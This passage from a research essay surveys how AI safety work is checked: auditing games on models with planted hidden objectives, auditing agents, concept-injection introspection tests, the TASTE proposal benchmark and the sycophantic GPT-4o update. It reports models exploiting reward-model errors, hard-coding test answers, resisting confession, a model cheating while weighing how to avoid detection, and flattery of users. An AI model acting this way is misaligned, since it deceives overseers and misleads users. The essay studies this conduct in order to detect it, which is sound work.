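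| Petri audits | Claude Sonnet 4.6 runs the conversation and grades it | No |

A scoring rule is an external check only if its answer key is one too. Arithmetic problems have factual answers, but if the key records what somebody thought was an appropriate use of personal information, an exact match shows only that the model agrees with that person. Whether a transcript can be checked externally depends on what the scorer looks for. If a hidden instruction tells the model to send an email, the scorer can check the log to see whether it sent one. But the scorer has to judge whether a long reply gave a criminal "meaningful partial assistance", a phrase from the Petri grading guide for jailbreaks.

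GSM8K and IFEval, the clearest external checks in the table, measured whether the models had stayed capable. Several of the tests that measured whether the models had become safer relied on model judges. In the Petri audits, a Claude model graded methods that another Claude model had devised. Models from the same family may share errors, so a behaviour that Claude wrongly considers safe could pass both design and grading. The tests scored by rules are less exposed to this problem.

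### Where people still decide

Bowkis and colleagues argued that an automated researcher's errors can go undetected on tasks where human judgment is flawed. Chen and colleagues reply that they consider this work comparatively safe to automate because, in the August study, "an objective benchmark, not a fallible human, decides whether a fix works".

This is true of one step, choosing among the proposed methods. Once the benchmarks were in place, the evaluator scored the trained models, so nobody picked from the 1,601 proposals by how convincing they sounded. That removes a source of error, particularly when agents produce more proposals than people can read.

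But the score's meaning depended on human decisions that could be wrong. People chose ten widely studied failures and small models with plenty of room to improve. They also decided which benchmarks represented each failure, what a judge should penalise and how much loss of ability was acceptable. The people who built the benchmarks supplied the labels or designed the procedures that produced them.

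Before accepting a benchmark, the researchers read about 25 examples and 25 model responses to check whether the labels were correct and the test produced the intended behaviour. A sample of 25 will reveal a benchmark that is mostly wrong but can easily miss a smaller problem. If 5 percent of the labels are wrong, the chance that a sample of 25 includes none of them is 0.95²⁵, or about 28 percent. A typical benchmark in the study had about 200 test questions, so ten could have wrong labels without anyone noticing.

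Relying on human judgment may be good enough for failures that people understand well. Most people can recognise when a model gives in to a user's false claim or obeys an instruction hidden in a web page. Some labels will be wrong, but a method is unlikely to do well on several benchmarks, an unseen one and an audit just by exploiting mistakes, unless they all share the same mistakes. The benchmarks are also public, so outsiders can inspect them and object. A developer who wants a model to resist prompt injection can use the winning method, read some transcripts and test the result on real documents.

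The same approach gives no score for a failure that nobody has thought of. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this and add that some failures may be too rare to measure or may appear only after days of work. If a model does something dangerous once in 100,000 conversations, a benchmark with 200 examples has about a 0.2 percent chance of detecting it, even if the examples perfectly reflect ordinary use. Thousands of methods could then receive the same perfect score, leaving the agents with nothing to optimise.

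The problem is harder still when people can see a failure but can't recognise it as one. Suppose a future system recommends a design for its successor and says the design is safe. To compute a PGR for the system's safety judgments, researchers would need a set of designs they already knew to be safe or unsafe. If they had a reliable way to tell, they could apply it directly to the new design.

Anthropic hopes that weak-to-strong training will eventually help with such problems. If agents found a training method that worked across many subjects with known answers, developers could use it to train evaluators for tasks without known answers, such as judging research plans. The strategy is sensible because success on many hidden answer keys would be some reason to trust the method elsewhere. The results so far are a reason for caution, since the April study's best method recovered only half as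 much of the gap in coding as in mathematics, and the second best made coding performance worse.

These experiments also don't capture one way a human supervisor differs from a small model. Qwen3-4B-Base may have learned facts that contradict its teacher's mistakes, but a powerful model trained largely on human writing may have learned the same misconceptions as its supervisors, in which case it couldn't correct their labels. In the experiments, the hidden answers exposed any mistake the student inherited. Without them, researchers could see that two trained models disagreed about a research plan, but not which was right.

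## Audits of models given a known hidden objective

Nobody has an answer key for the goals of an ordinary model, but researchers can create one by training a flaw, such as a secret goal or a bad habit, into a model. They then ask auditors who don't know the flaw to find it. Researchers call the altered model a "model organism", after the mice and fruit flies used in biology, and the exercise an "auditing game". Because the organisers know the flaw, they can mark an audit right or wrong without judging the model's character.

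### The 2025 auditing game

Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic ran the best-known game, described in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (March 2025). The model's hidden objective was to exploit reward models' errors to get high scores. According to *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026), the model was first trained on documents about an invented Oxford study, which listed 52 things that all reward models supposedly prefer. Some were harmless, such as recipes that include chocolate, and others were dangerous, such as not advising people to see a doctor. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of these preferences when talking to users.

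The other five showed whether the model had acquired a general objective or just 47 habits. We wouldn't expect a model with only habits to act on a preference it had merely read about. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, rebuilt the model from Meta's Llama 3.3 70B and found that it exploited the five withheld preferences. A version that learned by imitating high-scoring responses, without comparing them with low-scoring ones, generalised worse. Training towards an objective therefore doesn't guarantee that a model has it, so the organisers have to check that it does before they judge the auditors' answers.

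Four teams investigated Anthropic's original model. Three had its weights and training data, and all three found the objective. The fourth could only converse with the model, and failed. The successful teams searched the training data, tried unusual prompts and used sparse autoencoders, which split a network's internal activity into many signals called features, some of which correspond to recognisable ideas. With only four teams, which may have differed in skill and luck, the game can't show how much each kind of access helped. But *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) cites another 2025 game in which conversation alone was also not enough to identify models that deliberately underperformed on tests.

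One of the unusual prompts had the model write the user's next message instead of its own. In the original model, this revealed something about the reward-model errors in 1.2 percent of samples. Having it continue a text about "the assistant" in the third person did so in 11.4 percent. These rates are high enough for an auditor who can take many samples. At 11.4 percent, 20 independent samples have a 91 percent chance of including at least one revealing text. Both techniques revealed almost nothing on the Llama replica, although it had the same objective.

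### Auditing agents

With AI agents, researchers can repeat the same audit and compare tools, because an agent can start afresh every time, whereas a human team knows the answer after playing a game once. Bricken, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents*, gave Anthropic's game to an agent that could talk to the model, search its training data and inspect its features. The agent tended to fixate on its early ideas and won 13 percent of the time. Running many agents in parallel and pooling their findings raised the win rate to 42 percent.

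If each run has a 13 percent chance of success, ten independent runs will include at least one success 75 percent of the time. Someone who doesn't know the answer still has to recognise which of the ten reports is right, just as they would have to pick one correct program out of many attempts. Bricken and colleagues also used this game while developing the agent, so its score may overstate its ability.

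The agent's success raised another doubt. According to Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, a sparse autoencoder helped it only if the autoencoder had trained on the same documents as the model organism. The tool might then be little more than a complicated way of searching for incriminating text. They therefore tried a different tool, the natural language autoencoder, and trained it without those documents. One language model describes a piece of internal activity h in words, and another tries to reconstruct the activity from the description alone. Training reduces the squared distance between the original and the reconstruction ĥ,

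‖h − ĥ‖²,

so descriptions that preserve more information about h score better.

Nobody grades the descriptions during this training, and a false statement can help the reconstruction if it is close to the truth. The Decoder's *AI safety tests have a new problem* reports that general topics in the descriptions were right about 64 percent of the time, and specific quotes or numbers only 24 percent. Even so, agents with this tool found the root cause in 12 percent of runs without access to the training data. Agents limited to conversation or sparse autoencoders almost never did. The 12 and 13 percent figures aren't comparable, because the two studies used different agents and different marking criteria.

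More data didn't always help the agents. Those that could search only the documents from the start of training did better than those that could search everything. The agents with full access assumed that the fault came from later training and mostly looked there.

These results all concern one hidden objective, whereas AuditBench has 56 models with 14 different behaviours, including constant flattery, a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests and passing off hard-coded test answers as complete programs. Half of the models learned their behaviour from example conversations and half from documents describing it. The auditor was Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. It investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and ended each investigation with ten guesses. An investigation counted as a success if any of the guesses was correct.

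| What the auditor could use besides ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Continuations of raw text, from prompts that a second model wrote | 58.0% |
| The user's next message, from prompts that a second model wrote | 53.2% |
| Replies with a fixed opening, which a second model wrote | 51.6% |
| Transcripts from Petri, the automated audit tool | 30.9% |
| Responses after a push towards honesty in the model's internal activity | 22.3% |

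The three best tools relied on the second model to write their inputs. When the auditor had to write the inputs itself, the same techniques scored 34.5 to 35.0 percent, no better than chat. In two thirds of the runs that offered raw-text continuation, the auditor never tried it.

Extra evidence could also mislead the auditor. The push towards honesty often made models admit to faults they didn't have. Petri's transcripts helped the auditor find models that deferred to mistaken users, in 41 of 64 runs instead of 17. But the auditor found the models with strong views on animal welfare in only 37 of 64 runs, compared with 60 using chat alone, because it followed up Petri's suggestions instead of exploring. In another case, a sparse autoencoder picked out features for the format of programming contests, and the auditor failed to work out that the model was hard-coding test answers. Sheshadri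 and colleagues knew the right answer, so they could see that the evidence was there and the auditor had misread it.

### How organisers mark an audit

Someone still has to judge whether a report matches the planted flaw. An auditor might write that a model "tries to please its evaluators" when the recorded objective is to exploit known errors in reward models. AuditBench and the study by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues both use a model to make this judgment. In the latter, two researchers marked 22 reports by hand and adjusted the judge's instructions until its marks matched theirs. They had also widened the criteria that Bricken and colleagues used, which gave too little credit to evidence from inside the model. Comparing a report with a written objective is much easier than deciding whether a model is trustworthy, and other people can repeat the comparison.

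A bigger limitation is that these success rates count only correct guesses. Every AuditBench model has a planted behaviour, so an auditor isn't penalised for reporting one in every model it sees, and with ten guesses it can be wrong nine times and still succeed. It also gets no credit for finding real flaws that Llama already had, which Sheshadri and colleagues didn't remove. Adding unmodified models to the set would show how often an auditor reports a flaw that isn't there.

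Bricken and colleagues included models without planted flaws when they tested a second agent, which writes tests for a behaviour that researchers name in advance. In 88 percent of runs, its tests distinguished models with the behaviour from models without it. This task is easier than an open-ended audit because the agent is told what to look for. A third agent, which searches for any worrying behaviour, found seven of ten planted behaviours, but it did so by producing many suspicious transcripts that a person then had to read.

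### Asking a model about an injected concept

Auditors could simply ask a model about its goals if its answers were reliable. MASK has no independent record of what a model believes, but experimenters can create one by inserting a known concept into the model's internal activity, then ask whether the model notices it. Anthropic first released such an experiment in October 2025, and *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) describes it in full.

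Lindsey asked a model to "Tell me about" a word and recorded its activity a just before it replied. Subtracting the average for other words leaves a pattern v for that word alone:

v = a(word) − average of a(other words).

He then told the model that he might inject a thought and asked whether it detected one. In injection trials, he added s·v to the model's activity at one layer while it responded, where s sets the strength. In control trials, he added nothing. A response counted as a success only if it was coherent, reported an injection before mentioning the concept, and identified the concept. Without the requirement on order, a model that had already written about dust, for example, could have inferred the injection from its own text.

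At the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20 percent of trials. In 100 control trials, none of the released Claude models claimed to detect anything. That result is compatible with a false-alarm rate of up to 3 percent, so by Aksu's odds rule a "yes" from Opus 4.1 multiplies the odds of an injection by at least about seven. A "no" is only weak evidence that nothing was injected, because the model misses most injections. In one trial, Lindsey injected "ocean", and the model denied detecting anything but added that the ocean remained calm.

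To check whether an injection simply makes a model more likely to say yes, Lindsey injected the same patterns while asking unrelated questions to which the answer was no. The model didn't say yes more often. False alarms depended on training. Some versions of Claude that Anthropic had trained to avoid refusals, with less emphasis on honesty, often reported injections that hadn't happened.

Others have found the same effect in open models. In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) injected 821 concepts into a Qwen and a Llama model and recorded no false alarms in 30 and 50 control trials, respectively. But the models often detected an injection and then named the wrong concept, and "apple" was a common guess. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) reports that Google's Gemma 3 27B detected injections in 38.2 percent of trials across 500 concepts.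 The detection rate varied widely between concepts, with 55 at 90 percent or higher and 63 at zero.

The results also change with the setting. *Latent Introspection* (2026) found that a 70-billion-parameter Llama model's accuracy fell from 75.2 to 37.9 percent when the prompt included a document about introspection, while the same kind of document helped a Qwen model. It also cites an experiment in which suppressing a model's tendency to refuse raised its detection rate from 10.8 to 63.8 percent and its false alarm rate from zero to 7.3 percent.

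Researchers disagree about what the hits mean. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) accepts that models detect injections but suggests that they may only be responding to something irregular in their processing, without representing their own state. It cites a Qwen model that detected 95.5 percent of injections with no false alarms after being trained for the task, and warns that such training may install a special-purpose mechanism. If models are only detecting irregularities, this method offers little hope of revealing hidden objectives, because an objective acquired in training is part of a model's normal processing and may leave nothing irregular to report.

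### Whether planted flaws resemble natural ones

Audits have a similar problem, because researchers usually plant a flaw by briefly training a finished model on a narrow set of examples. Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that this changes a small, readable part of the network, and that a flaw that emerged gradually might be more diffuse and harder to find. Their models also exhibit the planted behaviour while playing a fictional assistant called PRISM-4.

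Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, tested how much the training method matters. They gave 61 small models one of three harmless quirks: repeating false facts about baking cakes, favouring Italian food, or bringing up submarines in military conversations. They used seven training methods and adjusted each so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often. They measured how well several tools could detect the quirk from the models' internal activity. One tool was an activation oracle, a language model that answers questions about another model's activity.

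The oracle's success varied widely between models that behaved almost identically. Reshuffling the training data made little difference, so chance in training can't explain the variation. The most realistic method worked the quirk into the examples of an ordinary training stage, and the resulting models were nearly always among the hardest for the oracle. It identified their quirks in 10.8 percent of cases, compared with an average of 41.1 percent across all seven methods. It averaged 16.3 percent on 96 further models that had learned a quirk by distillation from another model.

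This is good evidence that success on a typical model organism can overstate how well a tool would do elsewhere. But the models had only about a billion parameters, and the realistic method changed just one stage of training. Szablewski and colleagues expect flaws from earlier stages to be even harder to detect, but haven't tested this. Their best results also came from comparing the flawed model with a copy that lacked the quirk, and the developer of a new model may not have such a copy.

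Planted flaws can also be unrealistically hard to find. *How to Train Your Model Organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) re-examined 19 of the Lottery models and 80 from another collection, and found that planting a behaviour often damaged the rest of the model. Two models showed the same quirk about 71 percent of the time, but one repeated itself in ordinary conversation. The logit lens is a technique that translates a model's intermediate activity directly into words. Among the 19 Lottery models, it revealed more about the quirk in those that had kept more of their general knowledge (a correlation of 0.76). An auditor who failed to find a flaw in a damaged model might therefore have found the same flaw in an undamaged one.

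Their remedy is to average the trained model's parameters W₁ with those of the original model W₀:

W = (1 − q)W₀ + qW₁.

At q = 1 the model has the full behaviour and the damage, and at q = 0 it has neither. An intermediate value can preserve most of the behaviour with less damage. Averaging in this way assumes that a realistic flawed model should otherwise resemble the original. That is reasonable for damage to fluency, but a flaw that arose on its own might come with other changes, which averaging would also remove.

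### Varied models and flaws nobody planted

Nobody knows which training method best imitates a natural flaw, so Sheshadri and colleagues recommend testing auditors on many kinds of model. In AuditBench, the average success rate across tools was 51.3 percent for the easiest group, which was trained on documents, and 22.2 percent for the hardest, which was trained on example conversations and strongly resisted confessing. On the hardest group, no tool improved on plain chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. Tools for reading internal activity helped somewhat with the easiest models but on average made results worse on the most resistant ones.

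This variety protects developers from trusting a tool that works on only one kind of model. Adding unrelated training data, which is often done to make the models more realistic, was less dependable. In eight comparisons by Szablewski and colleagues, it made the quirk harder for the oracle to find in two, easier in two and about the same in four. The resistant models are useful as a stress test, but their 22.2 percent isn't a lower limit for natural flaws. A more capable model might hide a goal better, and an accidental flaw might not be hidden at all.

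Neither kind of test can replace finding natural flaws, and auditors have found some. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. Descriptions from the natural language autoencoder suggested that the model had decided the user's first language was really Russian, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues searched the training data and found prompts that had been translated into English but paired with untranslated responses. That data can be checked without relying on the autoencoder's descriptions. In another case from Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders*, Claude Mythos Preview cheated on a training task and the descriptions indicated that it was considering how to avoid detection, but no comparable record can confirm what it was considering.

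Where no such record exists, researchers can sometimes change the conditions and check whether the tool's readings move in the expected direction. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did this for a model's belief that it is being tested, which could make its behaviour in an audit misleading. The tool found signs of this belief in more than 5 percent of transcripts on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those ten the model never mentioned it. The tool also found signs of it in 2 of 50 ordinary coding sessions, both of which were about designing evaluations. Making the test questions more realistic tended to lower the readings, and adding a pattern associated with being tested raised them. The researchers conclude that the tool can detect the belief, but they do not conclude that its percentages measure how common or strong the belief is.

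These cases show that audits can find flaws nobody planted. They don't show how often audits succeed, because nobody knows how many flaws the same audits missed. A missed flaw becomes known only if someone later finds it another way.

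## Research proposals and user approval: judgments scored by human opinion

To test whether models can judge proposals for AI safety research, Anthropic used researchers' opinions as the answer key, because a new proposal doesn't come with a known right answer the way an audit of a planted flaw does. The researchers could be wrong, since whether a proposal would lead to useful work didn't depend on what they thought of it.

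When a company asks users whether they like a chatbot, by contrast, it is measuring their own reactions, which they can hardly be mistaken about. OpenAI gave such reactions more influence in an update to GPT-4o in April 2025, and withdrew the update within days. No external check covered the property that mattered in either case, which was the value of the research in Anthropic's and the benefit to users in OpenAI's.

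### How TASTE turns opinions into an answer key

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) presents a benchmark of paired research proposals. A model must identify the proposal in each pair that an experienced safety researcher preferred.

The researchers started with 93 proposals that people had written for Anthropic's Fellows Program, a four-month research fellowship. Claude Opus 4.6 worked out what question each proposal might have been meant to answer, then wrote 80 new proposals per question. Language models cut these to three per question, partly by favouring proposals that resembled the human ones, which left 135 proposals for 45 questions. One proposal would test whether a model trying to get past a monitoring system does better after seeing side effects of that system, such as delays in its responses.

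Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in AI safety rated the proposals. Four of them scored each set of three proposals on a scale from 1, for typical language-model output, to 5, for the work of a full-time safety researcher, and said how confident they were. The four then split into two pairs, and each pair discussed its disagreements and revised its scores. Baig and colleagues compared each researcher's preferences with those of the other pair, who had not been in the same discussion. Two people choosing at random would agree half the time.

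| Ratings | Agreement with the other pair |
|---|---|
| All, before discussion | 53% |
| All, after discussion | 49% |
| Strong confidence, before discussion | 59% |
| Strong confidence, after discussion | 68% |
| Strong confidence, after discussion, scores at least two points apart | 83% |

After a discussion, only the ratings that researchers held with strong confidence agreed clearly more often than chance. The rise from 59 to 68 percent comes from about 60 comparisons, so it could be luck, and the 83 percent comes from fewer than 20. Averaging the two partners' original scores gave only 57 percent, which is some evidence that talking added information the separate scores lacked.

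For the final benchmark, Baig and colleagues kept pairs in which one researcher was strongly confident about both proposals and scored them at least two points apart. The two proposals could come from different questions. This gave 166 pairs, but one proposal appeared in 40 of them. After they limited each proposal to ten appearances, 92 pairs remained, drawn from 50 proposals.

Baig and colleagues estimated human performance by comparing the labels with scores from researchers outside the original discussion. Often no other researcher had scored both proposals in a pair, so they drew a score for each proposal separately and checked which was higher. This agreed with the label 77 percent of the time. Agreement was 83 percent on the 50 pairs where another researcher did score both proposals, and about 70 percent on the 52 pairs left after removing the four most frequent proposals. A single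 researcher supplied 38 of the 92 labels, so the benchmark depends heavily on one person's taste.

### How the models did

Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had the highest score, 60 percent. The 19 models averaged 52 percent, and the lowest scored 41 percent. With 92 pairs, each score has a margin of error of about ten points either way, and the real margin is probably wider because some proposals appear in more than one pair. If 19 models had guessed independently, the best would typically have scored about 60 percent too.

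Fable 5 seems to have been doing more than guessing. Its score rose from 48 to 60 percent as it spent more effort on reasoning, and it reached 69 percent on pairs from different questions when it could see the questions. It scored only 31 percent on pairs that answered the same question. Both the researchers and the models were instructed to ignore how well a proposal answered its question, but the models often judged by that anyway. Hiding the question raised the scores of five leading models on same-question pairs by an average of 17 points, although there were only 18 such pairs.

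In *TASTE*, Baig and colleagues conclude that models perform worse than human researchers. On the forum LessWrong, a reader objected that the researchers had talked to each other and the models had not. One of the authors replied that a fairer conclusion might be that models do worse than pairs of researchers after a discussion. Another reader worked out that the researchers had spent about ten minutes on each proposal, including the discussion, and doubted that this was enough for a considered opinion.

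### Agreement and correctness

Suppose two researchers each pick the better proposal with probability p, and their errors are independent. They agree if both are right or both are wrong, so their agreement rate is

p² + (1 − p)².

If two people agree 77 percent of the time, the chance p that each is right could be either 0.87 or 0.13, because two people who are usually wrong can agree as often as two who are usually right.

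A shared bias is more plausible than experienced researchers being wrong 87 percent of the time, and pooling more judges doesn't remove it. Suppose the researchers all like proposals with some striking feature, and each chooses the one with more of it 87 percent of the time. They would still agree on 77 percent of pairs. If the more striking proposal is better in only 60 percent of pairs, each researcher is right just 57 percent of the time. Keeping only confident ratings with a large gap in scores would probably select the pairs where the feature stands out most, whether or not the more striking proposal is better, so agreement would rise but accuracy might not.

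Baig and colleagues had five models compare the proposals in each pair for importance and novelty. The models' overall preferences correlated strongly with their own importance ratings (0.56 to 0.83). The researchers' labels correlated only weakly with those importance ratings (0.07 to 0.23) and more strongly with the models' novelty ratings (0.36 to 0.51). The researchers may have a better sense of what is important, or they may be too fond of new ideas. In either case, the benchmark counts a model as wrong when it disagrees with their labels.

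The recorded discussions help show what higher agreement might mean. A language model sorted 129 disagreements by their main cause. In 17 percent, one researcher had misread the proposal, and in 9 percent, one didn't know about relevant earlier work. Clearing up such mistakes should make ratings more accurate as well as more alike. Another 23 percent came from different expectations about facts, such as how well a technique would work in new situations, which an experiment could in principle settle. In 21 percent, the researchers gave different weights to importance, novelty and the chance of finishing the project, and they could still disagree about those weights after carrying out every proposal in the benchmark.

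### Waiting for the research results

The obvious way to check a research idea's rating is to carry out the research. Reviewers in an earlier study scored ideas for work on language models from 1 to 10, as written proposals. In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) recruited 43 researchers to carry out those ideas. Each received one at random, had three months to work on it, and spent an average of 103 hours. Neither they nor the other experts who reviewed the finished work knew whether a person or Claude 3.5 Sonnet had written the idea.

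| Average score | Human ideas, on paper | Human ideas, carried out | AI ideas, on paper | AI ideas, carried out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.9 | 4.9 | 5.8 | 4.7 |
| Excitement | 4.4 | 4.5 | 5.7 | 3.9 |
| Effectiveness | 4.8 | 4.8 | 6.0 | 4.1 |
| Overall | 4.6 | 4.0 | 5.4 | 3.4 |

Reviewers scored the AI ideas higher than the human ideas as proposals, but slightly lower after the projects had been carried out. With 43 projects, the final difference could be chance, but the larger fall in the AI ideas' scores is unlikely to be. Scores before and after were only weakly correlated in most cases, and AI ideas rated more exciting as proposals tended to be rated somewhat less exciting afterwards. This is a reason for caution about any benchmark that relies on ratings of proposals, though Si and colleagues studied a different field and an older model. Their final scores were also opinions,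 but the reviewers had seen experimental results.

Some benchmarks don't use reviewers. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025) evaluates systems on 1,585 pairs of research ideas, where the task is to predict which idea later did better on a set of tests. A system trained for the task was right 77 percent of the time, while leading models of the time without such training did no better than guessing. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) similarly takes its correct answers from public leaderboards.

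*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested whether a model can choose good experiments as it goes along. The model was given a fixed problem, such as improving a small model's training data, and up to 40 hours on one chip. It proposed each experiment, a separate AI agent wrote and ran the code, and the model used the result to decide what to try next. Human experts worked under the same conditions. The best expert attempt used an estimated 2.3 times as much computing time as Claude Opus 5.5 needed to reach the same score (95 percent interval, 1.15 to 4.37).

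This looks very different from the near-random results on TASTE, where the earlier Claude Opus 5 scored 51 percent. But TasteVal supplies the problem and a numerical measure of success, and Jaffe and Sherburn chose tasks with quick, easily verified results. Researchers choosing a safety proposal must decide whether the problem is worth solving. In the LessWrong discussion, the TASTE author said it was uncertain how far judgment learned on checkable research would carry over to research that is hard to check.

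Other benchmarks take their answers from what researchers did later. *IdeaTaste* (2026) compares proposals that models wrote from the literature up to 2025 with papers that appeared in 2026. The models chose the same kinds of tasks and methods as the human researchers but rarely the same concrete plans. *TastyBench* uses how quickly a paper collects citations. As Jaffe and Sherburn note, it ranks finished papers, so a model may have seen them and their reception in training. Publications and citations are recorded facts, but they reflect what other researchers found interesting, so a model could score well by predicting what will be fashionable.

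Even when every proposed experiment is run, judging the value of the results can still depend on opinion. *rTaste* (Kanke, 2026) had six models propose and rank 415 small experiments, all of which a separate system attempted. Three model auditors then judged 194 of the experiments sound, valuable and new, but the study did not show that the proposing models' top choices were better than the experiment each had written first.

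The proposals in TASTE would take about four months, the length of the fellowship, to produce their first results. Checking all 50 with two researchers on each would take 400 person-months, or about 33 years of one person's time. The researchers would have to carry out the low-rated proposals too, to find any good ones the raters had missed. This would show how the experiments turned out, but it might take many more years to learn whether a result made a future AI system safer. By then, it could be impossible to separate one project's effect from everything else that had happened.

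### Making expert feedback go further

When expert opinions have to serve as the standard, developers will want to get by with fewer opinions. Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, tried to do this on two tasks that have no answer key. They trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to write short stories, and Claude Haiku 4.5 to plan the first experiment for a safety research project. A stronger Claude model stood in for the human expert, commenting on and scoring each answer.

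Training directly on the expert's scores worked best but needed around 100,000 of them. At ten minutes per plan, a person would need almost 17,000 hours. Ye and Benton instead had a weaker model, similar to the one in training, do most of the grading. This works for a while, but then the trained model learns to exploit the grader's mistakes, and the expert's opinion of its answers falls while the grader's scores keep rising. Ye and Benton therefore periodically asked the expert to comment on the latest answers and used the comments to correct the grader.

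They report the performance gap recovered, as in weak-to-strong training, with direct training on the expert's scores as the ceiling.

| Method | Short stories | Research plans |
|---|---|---|
| Weak grader, never corrected | 8% | 39% |
| Expert's guidance added to the grader's prompt | up to 35%, with 50 times fewer expert samples | about 35%, with 30 times fewer |
| Grader retrained on the expert's comments | about 80%, with up to 20 times fewer | 100%, with 10 times fewer |

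Retraining also recovered the whole gap for stories, with only three times fewer samples. The written comments made a large difference. A grader that learned from the expert's scores alone became unreliable within 200 training steps of each correction, probably because a number doesn't explain what was wrong with an answer.

These savings would make it practical to consult a few very good researchers instead of many average ones. But Ye and Benton tried only two tasks, with one or two runs of each method, and a language model is likely to be a more consistent expert than a group of people. The method also cannot improve on the expert's judgment. If the expert overrates plans that sound ambitious, a model that recovers 100 percent of the gap will have learned to write them.

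### The GPT-4o update

Users' opinions of a chatbot cost far less to collect than experts' opinions, and OpenAI had a great many of them. ChatGPT users can mark any answer with a thumbs-up or a thumbs-down. OpenAI reported that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement about the withdrawn update.

OpenAI trains its chat models with reinforcement learning on several reward signals at once, according to its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). These include whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and their relative weights shape how the model behaves. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and changed how the model used its memory of earlier conversations and more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately.

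Here is a simplified example with invented numbers. A user describes a bad business plan. A candid answer scores 0.8 on the main reward signal and 0.4 on user ratings, and a flattering one scores 0.5 and 0.9. If user ratings have a weight of w and the main signal has the rest, the candid answer gets the higher total only when

0.8(1 − w) + 0.4w > 0.5(1 − w) + 0.9w,

which means that w has to be below 0.375. Above that, training favours flattery, even though neither signal has changed. OpenAI has not published its actual weights, but it believes that the combined changes weakened the main signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

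OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April. The new model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. By Sunday 27 April, the company could see that something was wrong, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

Before the release, OpenAI's standard evaluations looked good. So did an A/B test, in which a small group of users got the new version and the company compared their reactions with everyone else's. Some of the expert testers, who talk to each model at length before a release, said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. They were mostly concerned about tone and style, and nobody explicitly reported sycophancy. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process, although researchers outside that process were studying related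 problems. It gave the favourable test results more weight than the testers' concerns and released the new version.

OpenAI later called this the wrong decision. It said it would add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing and let concerns about a model's behaviour block a release even when the A/B results are good. In its first statement, quoted in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), it said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

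The ratings came from real people reacting each day to the model's actual answers, not from an earlier evaluator, so the evaluation chain was not closed. They were also accurate in the sense that users who clicked thumbs-up presumably liked what they read. But OpenAI used approval as a proxy for benefit, and people sometimes like bad advice. Users rate an answer within seconds, before they see consequences that may last for years. More ratings would have measured approval more precisely without showing whether the answers helped.

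The testers' doubts were human opinions too, so the case doesn't show that measurements are worse than intuition. Testers can also reject a good model because they are used to the old one. In this case, their doubts were valuable because testers could notice a problem nobody had thought to measure. OpenAI's account doesn't say how many users the update harmed. OpenAI based its verdict that the release was a mistake largely on its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave and discourages sycophancy.

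### Preferences, reflection and values

OpenAI measured what users preferred. Companies can do this by recording which of two answers people choose, how often they come back and what they say in surveys. These measurements have common problems, such as users who never click on anything, but standard methods can reduce them.

Finding out what people would endorse on reflection is harder. A company could contact users a month later, tell them how similar decisions had worked out for others, and ask whether they were glad of the advice. That would probably have exposed some of GPT-4o's flattery. But the answers would depend on how long people had to think, what information they received and whom they talked to. An assistant that has persuaded someone to make a bad decision may also have persuaded them to feel good about it. And people may still disagree after reflecting. In one of the TASTE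 discussions, a researcher preferred a proposal because it was a simple first step, while her partner found it unoriginal. They understood each other's reasons but didn't change their rankings.

What people ought to value is a further question, and there is no generally accepted method for answering it. Philosophers disagree even about what such a method would measure.

Moral realists think that some things are good or bad whatever anyone believes. This fits the common view that a whole society can be wrong, as slave-owning societies were. Critics ask how we could detect such facts when careful people still disagree about them. Some realists reply that goodness is a natural property such as wellbeing. Researchers could then measure how much wellbeing an assistant produces, but this wouldn't show that wellbeing is what matters, or whether it consists of pleasure, getting what you want, or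 things like friendship and knowledge.

Constructivists think the right values are the ones people would accept under suitable conditions, such as being well informed and reasoning without favouring themselves. This view makes reflection central and gives researchers something to approximate. But somebody has to choose the conditions, and that choice seems to require values already.

Relativists hold that moral standards are correct only relative to a culture or a person. On this view, surveys can show much of what is right for a group, because they can find out what its standards are. But relativists have trouble explaining what a reformer who rejects those standards is right about. Expressivists think that calling something wrong mainly expresses an attitude and doesn't describe a fact. That explains why moral views move people to act, but expressivists have difficulty explaining why moral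 arguments can be valid or invalid like other arguments. Error theorists agree with realists that moral claims try to state facts, but believe that there are no such facts, so the claims are all false. This avoids the problem of detecting moral facts, but error theorists have to explain what people should do with moral language.

Developers have to decide how an assistant should respond to a bad business plan before this argument is settled. OpenAI's Model Spec includes one such decision, a rule against sycophancy, and a test can show whether a model follows it. Even if most users preferred a model that breaks the rule, OpenAI would still have to decide whether to keep it.

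## Deciding whether a new AI system is safe to deploy

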